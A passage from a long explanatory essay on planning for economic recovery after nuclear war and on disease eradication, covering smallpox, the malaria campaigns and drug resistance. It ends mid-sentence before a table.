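Rationing would stretch the food but also slow the repairs, because hungry people work more slowly. Cutting everyone to 80% makes the food last 15 months, but if work slows in proportion to rations, the restart takes almost 19 months and the survivors still run out. On that assumption no ration is small enough, because any cut stretches the food and the repairs by the same factor. A modest cut probably slows work by less than that, so rationing would help somewhat. A gradual return of production would also help. If production rose steadily from nothing to normal over 15 months, the survivors would need only seven and a half months of stocks.

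Winter expressed the finishing line as an equation. Let L be the number of workers and K the amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and so on. Output per worker, f(K/L), rises with capital per worker, but by less and less. The economy just supports itself when

L f(K/L) = cL + dK + R

where c is what each worker needs to live, d is the share of capital that wears out in each period, and R is the fixed claims. The smallest K that satisfies this is K*. An economy that starts below K* with no stocks collapses. If it has stocks, it can survive by reaching K* before they run out.

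Winter warned that such a simple model would probably give overoptimistic results, because the surviving capital would be the wrong mixture. A country might have plenty of capital overall but no oil refineries. One study from the late 1960s, which Hill summarises, found that enough refining capacity would survive two hypothetical attacks, but that seven more weapons would leave too little.

### The Office of Technology Assessment's four cases

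The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, for a plainer account of what nuclear weapons would do to civilians. The resulting report, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), examined four cases: an attack on one city, either Detroit or Leningrad; a ten-missile strike on oil refineries; a "counterforce" strike on the other side's nuclear forces; and a large attack on military and economic targets.

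OTA expected a counterforce strike to cause enormous economic losses but not to threaten America's economic viability. The main task would be to end the disruption rather than to rebuild industry.

After the large attack, recovery was in doubt. OTA thought few essential goods apart from medicines would be desperately short at first, partly because far fewer people would be using them. Restarting production would be much harder. OTA adopted Winter's idea of a race to restore production before stocks ran out. If the country lost, consumption would fall to the level of current production. That would probably weaken production further and lower consumption again. By the time this decline stopped, the United States might have "the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages". OTA estimated that failing to reach viability in the Soviet Union could kill as many people as the attack itself.

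The most serious problems would be organisational. People would not leave home to work if they expected looters, and they would want payment in something they could spend. Owners who reported a stock of fuel might lose it to the government, so they would have a reason to hide it. OTA's list has much in common with Hirshleifer's, but Hirshleifer took the historical cases as grounds for confidence, while OTA thought a weak government might be unable to restore money and property at all.

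*Recovery from Nuclear Attack* (Greene, Stokley and Christian, 1979), a review for FEMA, reached a similar view. Years of research had revealed no single factor that would rule out recovery, it reported, but nobody could prove that the country would recover. It called the lack of realistic plans for managing the surviving resources a possible "Achilles heel".

### One attack, then peace?

Greene and colleagues arranged the obstacles to recovery by when each would matter most:

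| Obstacle | Time after the attack |
|---|---|
| Blast and heat | 1–2 days |
| Lethal fallout | 2–20 days |
| Shortages of food, water and shelter | 5–50 days |
| Epidemics | 2 weeks to 1 year |
| Economic breakdown | 1–2 years |
| Late effects of radiation | 5–20 years |
| Ecological effects | 10–50 years |

This is a phase model with a single attack at the start, and blast appears only once, in the first two days. Greene and colleagues dealt with the enemy only by setting the condition that the United States "must not lose the war".

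Most of the economic studies assumed that the attack would be over before recovery began. At a 1967 conference sponsored by civil defence and emergency planning agencies, speakers drew their figures from two hypothetical attacks, one of 445 weapons and one of 800. The Office of Civil Defense's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Postattack Recovery from Nuclear War* (1967) records a consensus that economic recovery could be fairly rapid if there were no management problems. Twenty years later, Hill found little substantive research on an economy that kept breaking up during months of fighting, and made filling that gap the first recommendation.

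OTA was a partial exception. It noted that after a large attack on the Soviet Union, the government would have to choose between producing as much as possible in the undamaged areas, which would leave workers there exposed to further attacks, and protecting those workers but producing less.

Further attacks could easily change whether survivors restart production before their food runs out. Survivors who start with 12 months of food and need 9 months to restart production would, after six months, have six months of food and three months of work left. If a second strike then destroyed a quarter of the remaining food and added two months of repairs, they would have four and a half months of food for five months of work.

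Winter's equation can also represent a continuing war, because defence raises R and repeated damage raises d, as faster wear would. In this example with invented numbers, 100 workers produce 10√K units of output and need 60 units to live.

| Situation | Fixed claims, R | Capital lost per period, d | Capital needed, K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 10 | 5% | 53 |
| Higher defence spending | 20 | 5% | 70 |
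| Continuing damage | 10 | 15% | 63 |
| Both | 20 | 15% | 86 |

With the higher defence spending, no amount of capital would be enough once losses passed about 31% per period. The survivors would also have further to go to recover, while the enemy destroyed the capital they had.

### A presidency that could survive repeated strikes

By 1980, continuity-of-government planners no longer assumed a single attack. On 30 June, President Jimmy Carter signed a directive that required the presidency to survive "repeated attacks over a long period of time" (*Presidential Directive/NSC–58*, 1980, reproduced by the Office of the Historian). It called for a system that could support at least five possible successors by 1984 and ten by the late 1980s.

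According to a National Security Council paper, the locations of the main relocation bunkers were public, so planners had to assume that the Soviet Union would use as many weapons as it needed to destroy them. The paper compares several ways of hiding a presidential successor for 30 days. A submarine is hard to find, but it must keep quiet to stay hidden, and a president has to send many messages. A surface ship can send them, but its radio signals could reveal its position. The most cost-effective option seemed to be small teams moving at random between ordinary buildings, such as motels and schools, with portable communications equipment. The Council presented this as a starting point rather than a firm finding.

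Hiding also made it harder to govern. A study of command systems published by the National Security Archive concluded that a president could try to escape or to command the forces, but not both. FEMA had to develop ways to locate and authenticate scattered successors, since several people might each believe they were president.

Adding successors helps less as a war goes on. Suppose the enemy has a 20% chance each week of finding and killing each successor. With five successors, the chance that at least one is alive is 93% after four weeks but 30% after 12 weeks. With ten, the chance after 12 weeks is still only 51%.

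In July 1980 Carter signed a second directive, on the use of nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012), White House officials imagined a prolonged conflict in which commanders would strike, check the results and strike again. The Reagan administration continued to plan for protracted nuclear war in its defence guidance of March 1982, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* recounts. Yet Reagan said publicly the next month that nobody could win a nuclear war.

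The 1980 continuity directive planned for the government to function under repeated attack, but it still placed recovery after the war. It gave the president control of domestic affairs during the conflict and of "the national recovery after the war has ended".

### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents". Organisations write them for events nobody knows how to manage, and use them mainly to persuade the public, and sometimes themselves, that somebody is in control. The plans can do this by likening an unfamiliar event to a familiar one, such as a nuclear war to a large natural disaster. The planners knew they had little evidence. In opening the 1967 conference, Greene conceded that "there is no actual nuclear-attack experience that is relevant".

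*The Counterfeit Ark* (1984), edited by Jennifer Leaning and Langley Keyes, is the best-known critique of American civil defence. It focuses on crisis relocation, a plan to move people out of likely target areas in the days before an attack. The plan needed days of warning, orderly traffic, and small towns able to shelter and feed several times their usual population. An enemy could aim at the places evacuees had gone, or take the evacuation as a sign that the United States was about to strike first. The Cato Institute also questioned crisis relocation and argued that studies had greatly understated the damage nuclear war would do to society.

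Nuclear winter posed a more basic problem for recovery planning. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the land sharply. Greene and colleagues had expected any change in climate to be temporary, and OTA's account of recovery assumed no significant ecological damage. If harvests failed for several years, a 12-month food supply would run out even if survivors repaired every factory in nine months. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people. Scientists still dispute how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere, but a recovery plan that ignores the possibility of nuclear winter is hard to defend.

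Defenders of civil defence can reply that a plan is worth having even if it would not save the whole country. Fallout loses about 90% of its intensity between one hour and seven hours after an explosion, and about 99% by the end of two days, so people who know to stay inside a solid building could avoid a fatal dose. Some of the economic proposals were also cheap. Hill cites a study from the late 1960s which estimated that investing $295 million in key industries would allow the surviving economy to support 200 million people instead of 151 million. Winter thought this kind of model too optimistic, but the investment would have been worthwhile even if it had saved only a small fraction of those additional 49 million people.

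Critics also feared that such plans would make leaders more willing to go to war. That effect would have to be fairly large to outweigh the benefits. A plan that cut the deaths in a war by 10% would save lives on average unless it made war at least about 11% more likely. Nobody has a good way to measure that effect. The case for advice about fallout is strong because giving it requires little of the government and would hardly tempt a president into war. Crisis relocation is much harder to justify, since it depended on the enemy allowing several days for it and could have looked like preparation for an attack.

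### What remains today

Continuity planning has outlasted the Cold War, and The Black Vault's *Continuity of Government* notes that in the United States it now covers more than nuclear emergencies. The government activated its continuity plan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and rotated senior officials through sites outside Washington. A 2017 federal directive requires agencies to list their essential functions, name successors, delegate authority in advance and prepare other places to work. They must be running again within 12 hours and able to continue for up to 30 days, the same period the National Security Council asked for in 1980. Britain gave up its regional bunkers, but under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 ministers who make emergency regulations must still appoint a coordinator for each affected region.

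Less of the economic planning remains. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still allows the US government to put its own orders ahead of other customers', and the country keeps reserves of medicines and oil. American guidance on nuclear explosions now focuses on the first one to three days, when sheltering from fallout saves the most lives. It includes much less on decisions months later, such as whether to use the remaining fuel for tractors or for rebuilding a refinery that the enemy may strike again.

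## When can a hazard be removed for good?

Once a hazard is gone for good, a government doesn't have to worry about rebuilding the same refinery twice because of it. Smallpox is the only human disease that people have deliberately eradicated. They tried to eradicate malaria at about the same time and failed, although they had a powerful insecticide and eliminated the disease from dozens of countries.

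### From control to extinction

Dowdle (1998), in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets out five levels of success against a disease, which scientists agreed at a workshop in 1997:

| Level | What people achieve | Where | Must they keep working at it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease falls to a locally acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
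| Elimination of disease | Nobody falls ill | One region | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of infection | Nobody catches the infection | One region | Yes, to stop it coming back | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | Nobody catches it again | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The germ no longer exists in nature or in laboratories | Everywhere | No | None |

A country that has eliminated measles still has to vaccinate every new generation, because travellers can bring the virus back. Vaccination can stop only once the virus has been eradicated worldwide. Officials have blurred the distinction between elimination and eradication by speaking of "elimination as a public health problem", a goal that can be met while many people are still infected. In conclusions published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a working group suggested dropping the word "elimination"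 and referring to degrees of control instead.

Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease is eradicable: there is a way to interrupt transmission, there is a practical test for infections that could spread, and the germ depends on humans to survive. Yellow fever lacked the third. An American foundation chose it for worldwide eradication in 1915, but in the 1930s scientists realised that the virus also lived in wild animals, where no campaign could reach it.

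### How much immunity is enough?

A virus dies out if each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case, so people can eradicate it without destroying every copy.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections caused by one case when everyone is susceptible. Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, shows how much vaccination it takes to stop a disease. If a share p of the population is immune, only 1 − p of the people a patient would have infected can still catch the disease. Each case then causes

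R = (1 − p)R0

new cases. R falls below 1 when p is greater than 1 − 1/R0. For an R0 of 5, the threshold is 80%, so a campaign can miss almost one person in five and still succeed. For an R0 of 100, it is 99%.

If a vaccine works in only 90% of people, a campaign has to reach 89% of the population (80/0.9) when R0 is 5. When R0 is 100, it would have to reach 110%, so vaccination alone could not succeed.

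The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose R0 is 5 and a country has two districts of equal size that rarely mix. If one vaccinates everybody and the other only 60%, the national average is 80%, but each case in the second district still causes two more. R0 also varies from place to place. Barrett notes that smallpox was harder to eliminate in the Indian subcontinent than in Africa, partly because people in the subcontinent lived closer together.

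### Finding every case of smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959 and began an intensified campaign in 1967. The disease was still killing 1.5 to 2 million people a year.

*Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), the official history, explains why smallpox was a good target for eradication. The virus had no animal host. One dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection, and the vaccine survived tropical heat. Patients infected others only once they had a rash, which villagers could recognise as easily as doctors. New cases took 10 to 14 days to appear, so epidemics grew slowly.

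The original plan combined mass vaccination with a system for finding and containing outbreaks. Vaccinators aimed to reach at least 80% of people everywhere. WHO chose that target because it seemed achievable, though it is also the herd immunity threshold for a disease with an R0 of 5.

*Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (Lane, 2006) describes how mobile teams in western and central Africa went from village to village and vaccinated whoever came to a collection point. In the first months of the smallpox campaign, William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so his team looked for patients and vaccinated the people around them. The outbreaks stopped. His memoir, *House on Fire*, compares this method to pouring water on the burning house rather than on its neighbours.

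The threshold formula helps explain why it worked. Protecting 85% of the people whom each patient would otherwise infect reduces R as much as making 85% of the whole country immune, but takes far less vaccine. With an R0 of 5, each case would then cause 0.75 new ones, so a hundred cases would shrink to about one after 16 rounds of infection, or roughly six months. Health workers had time to vaccinate these people because the disease spread slowly and the vaccine still worked if given within a few days of exposure.

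Some of the smallpox campaign's staff wanted to stop mass vaccination and devote all resources to finding cases. D. A. Henderson, who directed the campaign at WHO, disagreed. In Healio (2013), he credited Foege's method but pointed out that many countries had eliminated smallpox before 1967. The two methods also support each other. If half the population is immune, an R0 of 5 falls to 2.5, and health workers need to protect only a little over 60% of susceptible contacts instead of 80%.

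By September 1973 smallpox remained in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. According to Fenner and colleagues, it persisted in India despite high levels of immunity, partly because local health staff often suppressed reports of cases. Smallpox also travelled further in India than in Ethiopia. In 1974 and 1975, 18% of the Indian outbreaks that investigators could trace had come from another state or country, while in Ethiopia about 2% had come from another province.

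India responded by searching every village, and later every house. Each national search used more than 120,000 health workers, who showed people a picture of a patient and offered a reward for reporting a case. Supervisors reported that the first search had covered 90% of villages, but separate teams found that the true figure was less than half. From then on, independent checkers visited a sample of places after each search. Workers had to repeat the search wherever coverage was below 85%, later 90%.

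WHO seldom spent more than $2.4 million a year from its regular budget on the campaign behind these searches, and never had more than 150 professional staff working on it. Civil wars disrupted the work in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. Eradication was possible without peace, but only if teams could get back into an area before the virus had spread far.

The last person to catch endemic smallpox was an unvaccinated hospital worker in Somalia, in October 1977.

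### Proving that nothing is left

An absence of reported smallpox cases could have meant that the virus had gone or that surveillance was missing cases. WHO required at least two years without a case, in a country that was actively searching, before accepting that transmission had stopped. This was a wide margin, since Fenner and colleagues report that workers in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria had found overlooked outbreaks after they thought transmission had ended, but always within 34 weeks.

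A hidden chain of infection was also unlikely to last for two years. In a remote valley it would die out, as measles does on a small island, and in a city it could continue only by causing hundreds of visible cases.

Repeating a search adds little if it misses the same villages every time. WHO therefore tested the searches by requiring workers to report chickenpox as well as smallpox, since chickenpox causes a similar rash and was still common. If a district reported hardly any chickenpox, people there were probably not looking, and special teams searched it again.

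Governments then had to convince outsiders that they had eliminated smallpox. Each wrote a report on how it had done so and how well it could detect new cases, and an international commission checked the report by visiting wherever it chose. The commissioners were independent of both the government and WHO, because WHO had an interest in announcing success. On 8 May 1980, after special measures in 79 countries, WHO's member states accepted that smallpox was gone worldwide. Countries could stop routine vaccination and no longer had to demand vaccination certificates from travellers.

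This kind of proof works only for some diseases. It worked for smallpox because the disease had no animal host, caused very few infections without symptoms, and had no dormant stage. Fenner and colleagues note that the same test would not work for tuberculosis, which can lie dormant in people who feel well.

Smallpox has been eradicated, but the virus still exists because laboratories kept it. Some experts wanted WHO to require the destruction of every stock, but WHO decided it could not enforce this because nobody could inspect every freezer in every laboratory. Stored copies of an AI would raise the same difficulty. In 1978, the year after the last endemic case, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus, and one person died. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks.

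### The malaria programme of 1955 to 1969

WHO started its malaria programme in 1955, 12 years before the intensified smallpox campaign. The malaria programme relied mainly on the insecticide DDT, which workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes often rest after biting.

The reasoning came from a model that the British doctor Ronald Ross began and George Macdonald developed in the 1950s. A mosquito has to bite an infected person, survive while the parasite matures inside it, and then bite someone else. In Macdonald's version:

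R0 = m a² b sⁿ / (−r ln s)

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person, a is the number of times each mosquito bites people per day, and b is the chance that an infectious bite infects someone. s is the chance that a mosquito survives a day, n is the number of days the parasite takes to mature, and r is the rate at which infected people recover.

Halving the number of mosquitoes halves R0. Shortening their lives does much more, because a mosquito has to survive all n days before it can infect anyone. The following figures take n as 10 and assume that 10% of mosquitoes die each day without spraying:

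| Mosquitoes that die each day | R where it starts at 5 | R where it starts at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 15 |
| 30% | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

Spraying could therefore stop malaria without killing every mosquito. If it kept R below 1 for about three years, most infected people would recover, and few would be left to infect mosquitoes when spraying ended. Planners also hoped to finish before mosquitoes became resistant to DDT.

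WHO turned this into a phase model of its own:

- **Preparation:** staff surveyed the country, mapped its houses and trained sprayers.
- **Attack:** they sprayed every house in malarial areas, usually for several years.
- **Consolidation:** they stopped general spraying, and looked for and treated the remaining cases. To enter WHO's register of malaria-free areas, a country had to show no transmission for three years, with no general mosquito control in the last two.
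- **Maintenance:** the ordinary health services watched for cases from abroad.

The riskiest step was from attack to consolidation. A person vaccinated against smallpox stays immune for years after the vaccinators leave, but DDT on a wall wears off within months. R then climbs back towards R0, and only quick detection and treatment can stop the remaining infections from spreading. Malaria is also harder to detect than smallpox was, because people can carry the parasites without feeling ill, and one common species can lie dormant in the liver.

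Sri Lanka is the best-known example of a hazard returning after it was nearly eliminated. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reports that spraying had reduced malaria there from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, 11 of them imported. The country entered the consolidation phase of eradication in 1964 and stopped spraying. Surveillance had weakened, and people were moving around the country for mining and farm work. Cases rose from 150 in 1964 to 538,000 in 1969, about fivefold a year on average.

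Malaria came back in India because the country ran short of DDT. Cases had fallen from an estimated 100 million a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. The United States then stopped providing DDT, and India fell more than 30% short of what it needed. By 1976 it had 6 million cases.

Mainland Africa south of the Sahara, which had the most malaria, was never part of the worldwide programme. *Sixth Africa malaria day in 2006* suggests the reasons included the abundance and efficiency of the mosquitoes, the cost, and the likelihood of constant reinvasion. The table above shows why the mosquitoes were a reasonable worry. Spraying that would easily end transmission where R0 is 5 might leave R well above 1 where R0 is 100. In pilot projects at Garki, in northern Nigeria, spraying and preventive drugs cut the share of people infected to under 5%, but it returned to about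 50% soon after these measures stopped.

In 1969, WHO gave up on eradicating malaria within a fixed time, but its programme still achieved a great deal. Cohen and colleagues cite a count of 50 successful national elimination programmes, most from this period, and found later resurgences in only four. Sri Lanka also eventually eliminated malaria, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016.

### What happens when control weakens

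Cohen and colleagues searched the literature for cases in which malaria had risen again after control measures had reduced it. They found 75, in 61 countries, from the 1930s to the 2000s. Most had several suggested causes:

| Suggested cause | Resurgences (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or new irrigation | 44 |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 |

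Programmes most often weakened because they were short of money. Sometimes donors or governments cut the money because the programme had worked. Swaziland reduced its malaria staff from 36 to seven once people no longer considered the disease a serious problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed. In the highlands of western Kenya, spraying had cut the share of people infected to 2% or less by 1957, when local funding replaced WHO's support. Spraying cost as much as the district's whole health budget, so it stopped.

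The evidence for these causes is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Only 16% of the suggested causes came with detailed analysis, although 60% of those still concerned weaker programmes. The review also looked only at places where malaria came back, so it can't show how often countries cut their programmes without a resurgence. But in the pilot projects, malaria rebounded soon after workers stopped, which makes it hard to doubt that withdrawing control is dangerous where R0 is high.

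Better housing and health care can lower R0 itself. People with screened windows get fewer bites, and those who live near a good clinic recover sooner and infect fewer mosquitoes. *Resurgent and delayed malaria*, a later review, argues that a resurgence is not inevitable if a country has made lasting progress against mosquitoes or in access to treatment. If so, rebuilding houses and clinics helps remove the hazard, and there is no reason to put it off until the hazard has gone.

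Malaria today is mostly under control in Dowdle's sense, which means the work has to continue. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* estimates 282 million cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before, with 94% of them in Africa, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026). About 610,000 people died. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) reports that newer bed nets, vaccines and other tools helped prevent an estimated 170 million cases and 1 million deaths that year. Because these tools helped prevent more deaths than malaria caused, control can be well worth having even if it never leads to eradication.

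Some countries are still eliminating malaria. WHO had certified 47 as malaria-free by April 2026, including three in 2025 (*World Malaria Day 2026*). In Botswana, cases rose from 290 in 2024, when the country looked like a candidate for certification, to 2,451 in 2025, and deaths rose from two to 16 (allAfrica, *Botswana Records Sharp Rise in Malaria Cases*, 2026).

### How much is eradication worth?

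Suppose that controlling a disease will cost $100 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 4%, these payments are worth $100 million/0.04, or $2.5 billion, today, because $2.5 billion invested at 4% would pay $100 million every year. If eradication were certain and immediate, the savings on control alone would justify spending up to $2.5 billion on it. If the campaign had an even chance of success, they would justify at most $1.25 billion.

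The true figure could be higher, because eradication also prevents the illness and death that control still allows. But if success took ten years and control had to continue in the meantime, the savings would be worth about $1.7 billion today, and an even chance of them would be worth only about $840 million. The discount rate matters just as much, since the original $1.25 billion would double at a rate of 2%.

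*Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004) argues that when eradication is feasible, it never makes sense to hold a disease just short of it. With an R0 of 5, vaccinating 79% of people every year costs nearly as much as vaccinating 81%, but 81% would eradicate the disease, while 79% would mean paying for vaccination indefinitely. A government should therefore either accept a fairly low level of control or eradicate the disease. Barrett adds that eradication may be cheapest when a disease is new, since fewer people need vaccinating before it has spread.

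Eradicating smallpox saved far more money than it cost. Barrett estimates that about $100 million of international money saved the world $1.35 billion a year, a return of about 450 to 1 at a 3% discount rate. That leaves out what the affected countries spent themselves, and Barrett's earlier paper gives a ratio of about 90 to 1. Both ratios assume that the campaign succeeds. Earlier attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed, so in 1967 a cautious planner might have given smallpox eradication a one in five chance. Even at those odds, the expected return would have been about 18 to 1 using the lower ratio.

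Failure can also make the next campaign harder to fund. The malaria programme's troubles made governments reluctant to support smallpox eradication, and WHO's members approved the smallpox programme's first budget by only two votes.

An eradication programme can limit the losses from failure by being ready to switch to control. *Global Eradication of Lymphatic Filariasis* models this for a parasitic disease that can cause severe swelling of the legs. In the model, the option to switch was more valuable when eradication was less certain. The malaria programme lacked a good fallback in countries that stopped spraying before they could reliably find the remaining cases.

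### The last country

Barrett calls eradication a "weakest link" problem because the result depends on whichever country does least. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but the disease returned from South Africa. Somalia also had to eliminate it again after travellers brought it back.

The last country with a disease may have little reason to eliminate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that elimination would cost the country $30 million and save it $20 million, while saving everyone else $500 million. The country would lose $10 million by acting, although the world as a whole would gain $490 million. WHO cannot force it to act, so other countries would have to persuade it or pay at least $10 million of the cost.

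Barrett estimates that the United States alone saved about $150 million a year once it could stop vaccinating against smallpox, so it would have gained even if it had paid all of the international costs of eradication. It still didn't offer to, probably because it hoped others would contribute. Eradication can also be held back by problems other than money. Barrett's model assumes that governments can eliminate a disease if they choose to, but India had tried and failed before the international campaign, and a government at war may not control the places where the disease remains.

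A single country can also undo a successful eradication by releasing a stored virus, deliberately or by accident. Most people alive today have never had a smallpox vaccination, so the virus would spread more easily now than in 1977, and some governments still pay to store vaccine. In the example above, if such precautions cost $20 million a year, an even chance of eradication would justify spending at most $1 billion instead of $1.25 billion.

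## How is a disease managed when it stays and evolves?

Governments have eradicated smallpox, but they live with almost every other human infection. They pay for surveillance, treatment and vaccination every year, with no planned end date. If a germ also evolves, they have to keep replacing drugs and vaccines that stop working.

### What "endemic" means

A disease is in endemic equilibrium when each case causes one new case on average, so the number of cases stays roughly level. With an R0 of 5, this happens when 80% of people are immune. If fewer are immune, cases rise and leave more people immune. If more are immune, cases fall until births or fading immunity add people who can be infected.

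The number of cases at equilibrium depends on how fast people become susceptible. Suppose a country has a steady population of 10 million and 100,000 births a year. If one infection gives lifelong immunity, about 80,000 people a year catch the disease, most of them children. If immunity lasts five years on average, about 1.7 million catch it each year. A virus that evolves past people's immunity has much the same effect as fading immunity, which helps explain why adults catch influenza repeatedly.

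An endemic disease can be severe. Malaria still kills more than half a million people a year in Africa, and the burden has barely changed in recent years, according to Wernsman Young, Meier-Scherling and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping the prevalence of molecular markers of Plasmodium falciparum artemisinin partial resistance*.

### From emergency to routine

Influenza has the best-established routine for keeping up with an evolving virus. Since 1952 WHO has run a network of laboratories, now in well over 100 countries, that collect samples from patients all year. The laboratories check whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognise the viruses in circulation. Experts meet each February to recommend strains for the next northern winter, and each September for the southern one.

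Manufacturers need about six months to make the doses, so the experts have to forecast, and sometimes they get it wrong. In the winter of 2014–15, most of the H3N2 influenza viruses in the United States had changed since the February meeting. The vaccine cut the risk of illness by only about 19%, compared with 40–60% in a good year. The next review was already scheduled, so the experts could correct the mistake without anyone declaring an emergency.

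COVID-19 moved from emergency to routine management while it was still killing thousands of people a week. WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023. On that day its director-general said the disease had killed someone every three minutes during the previous week, or about 3,400 people. WHO said it ended the emergency because deaths and hospital admissions were falling and most people had some immunity. It then issued standing recommendations on surveillance and vaccination, and its advisers began reviewing the vaccine strains regularly, as they do for influenza.

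This meant the emergency measures could end even though the hazard remained. The decision was reasonable because few people will accept emergency powers indefinitely. But many countries also cut back testing and reporting, which made the continuing deaths easier to overlook.

A permanent programme against malaria involves repeatedly revising guidelines and replacing drugs. According to MESA's *WHO guidelines for malaria (September 2026)* (2026), WHO's September 2026 treatment and prevention guidelines replaced ten earlier versions published since February 2021. That is a new version about every seven months. WHO also advises countries to withdraw a drug once resistance makes it fail in 10% of patients. *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy* (Read, Day and Huijben, 2011) points out that poor countries often wait longer. It cites a plan to keep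 developing replacement drugs until malaria is eradicated, which would cost more than $2.5 billion in the first decade and $1.5 billion in each later one.

Funding for this work is less permanent than the disease. International sources provided about 56% of malaria funding in 2024, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025 partner briefing* (2025). In October 2026, WHO listed shrinking donor funding among the reasons Africa was missing its malaria targets (allAfrica).

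### How countermeasures breed resistance

An insecticide kills the mosquitoes that are susceptible to it and leaves any resistant ones to breed. In 1951, researchers in Greece found malaria mosquitoes that could survive DDT, only a few years after spraying began. Farmers added to the problem by spraying the same chemical on crops.

Changing how insecticides are applied may not be enough to slow resistance. Read and colleagues describe an experiment in Mexico that randomly assigned 24 villages to one of four ways of applying insecticides. None of the methods meant to manage resistance slowed its spread. Read and colleagues suggest targeting malaria transmission rather than mosquito numbers. Only older mosquitoes pass the parasite on, so an insecticide that killed only those could stop transmission. Most mosquitoes would already have laid their eggs before it killed them, so resistance would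 give them little advantage.

How quickly resistance appears depends partly on how many mutations it requires. *A framework for assessing the risk of resistance for anti-malarials in development* compares two malaria drugs. Resistance to chloroquine requires several mutations and took decades to emerge, while resistance to atovaquone requires only one, and doctors found it almost as soon as they began using the drug.

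Once resistance exists, it can spread without arising again. According to Read and colleagues, chloroquine failed in Africa because the descendants of a single resistant parasite from Asia spread across the continent.

Drug resistance can also decline. In Kenya, the share of malaria parasites with the main marker of chloroquine resistance fell from 70% in 2003 to 10% in 2015, after the country had switched drugs (*Resistance to Antimalarial Monotherapy Is Cyclic*). This suggests that resistant parasites are at a disadvantage when nobody is using the drug. Wernsman Young and colleagues found that the marker is still common in the Horn of Africa, where doctors still use chloroquine to treat another species of malaria.

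### Artemisinin resistance in Africa

The main malaria treatments now combine artemisinin, which kills parasites quickly but leaves the body within hours, with a partner drug that lasts much longer. In partial resistance, artemisinin takes longer to clear the parasites, though the partner drug usually still cures the patient. Scientists track this resistance through mutations in the parasite's *kelch13* gene.

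Researchers identified malaria parasites with partial resistance to artemisinin in western Cambodia in 2008. One mutation reached about 86% of parasites in parts of the country within 12 to 16 years, according to *Understanding the global rise of artemisinin resistance*. Parasites there also became resistant to the drugs given with artemisinin, and by 2016 some combinations were failing in up to half of patients.

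The mutations arose separately in Africa. Wernsman Young and colleagues combined 3,806 surveys and estimated that by 2024 about 26% of parasites in northern Uganda and 39% in northern Rwanda had one of them. The area where they were confident that the share exceeded 5% grew from about 5,900 square kilometres in 2013 to 189,000 in 2024. These estimates are rough because large areas have few or no samples. For one mutation in Kigali, the estimate was 36%, with a plausible range of 7% to 80%.

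WHO has confirmed partial resistance, meaning slow clearance in more than 5% of patients, in Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania, and suspects it in four more countries. The evidence from 2026 suggests it is still spreading:

- A nationwide genetic survey found widespread resistance markers in Ethiopia, as reported in allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Growing Malaria Drug Resistance Posing Threat to Frontline Treatment* (2026).
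- *Spatial surveillance of Plasmodium falciparum Kelch 13 mutations*, published in October, reports the first genetic evidence of suspected partial resistance in Baringo, Kenya.

The combinations still work well in most trials in Africa. But *Spatio-temporal trends of the prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum antimalarial drug resistance markers* (2026) lists eight countries where the most common combination cured fewer than 90% of patients in at least one study. Four of them are in West Africa, where *kelch13* mutations are rare, so artemisinin resistance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

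Parasites can also evolve in ways that hide them from surveillance. Some lack the protein that common rapid tests detect. *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I* found signs that this trait and a resistance mutation were increasingly occurring together in northern Ethiopia. A patient whose parasites have both could falsely test negative and, if treated anyway, respond slowly to the drug.

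### Why two drugs are better than one

A heavy malaria infection contains about 10<sup>12</sup> parasites. If one in 100 million (10<sup>−8</sup>) is resistant to a drug, 10,000 parasites will survive it and can multiply. If a second drug works differently, and resistance to it is equally rare and independent, the chance that a parasite resists both is 10<sup>−8</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 10<sup>−16</sup>. Treatment with both drugs would then be expected to leave one surviving parasite in every 10,000 such infections.

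That is excellent protection for one patient, but there are about 280 million cases of malaria a year. Read and colleagues estimate that at least 10<sup>20</sup> parasites could encounter a new drug annually. The table compares the figure above with one that WHO has used as an illustration:

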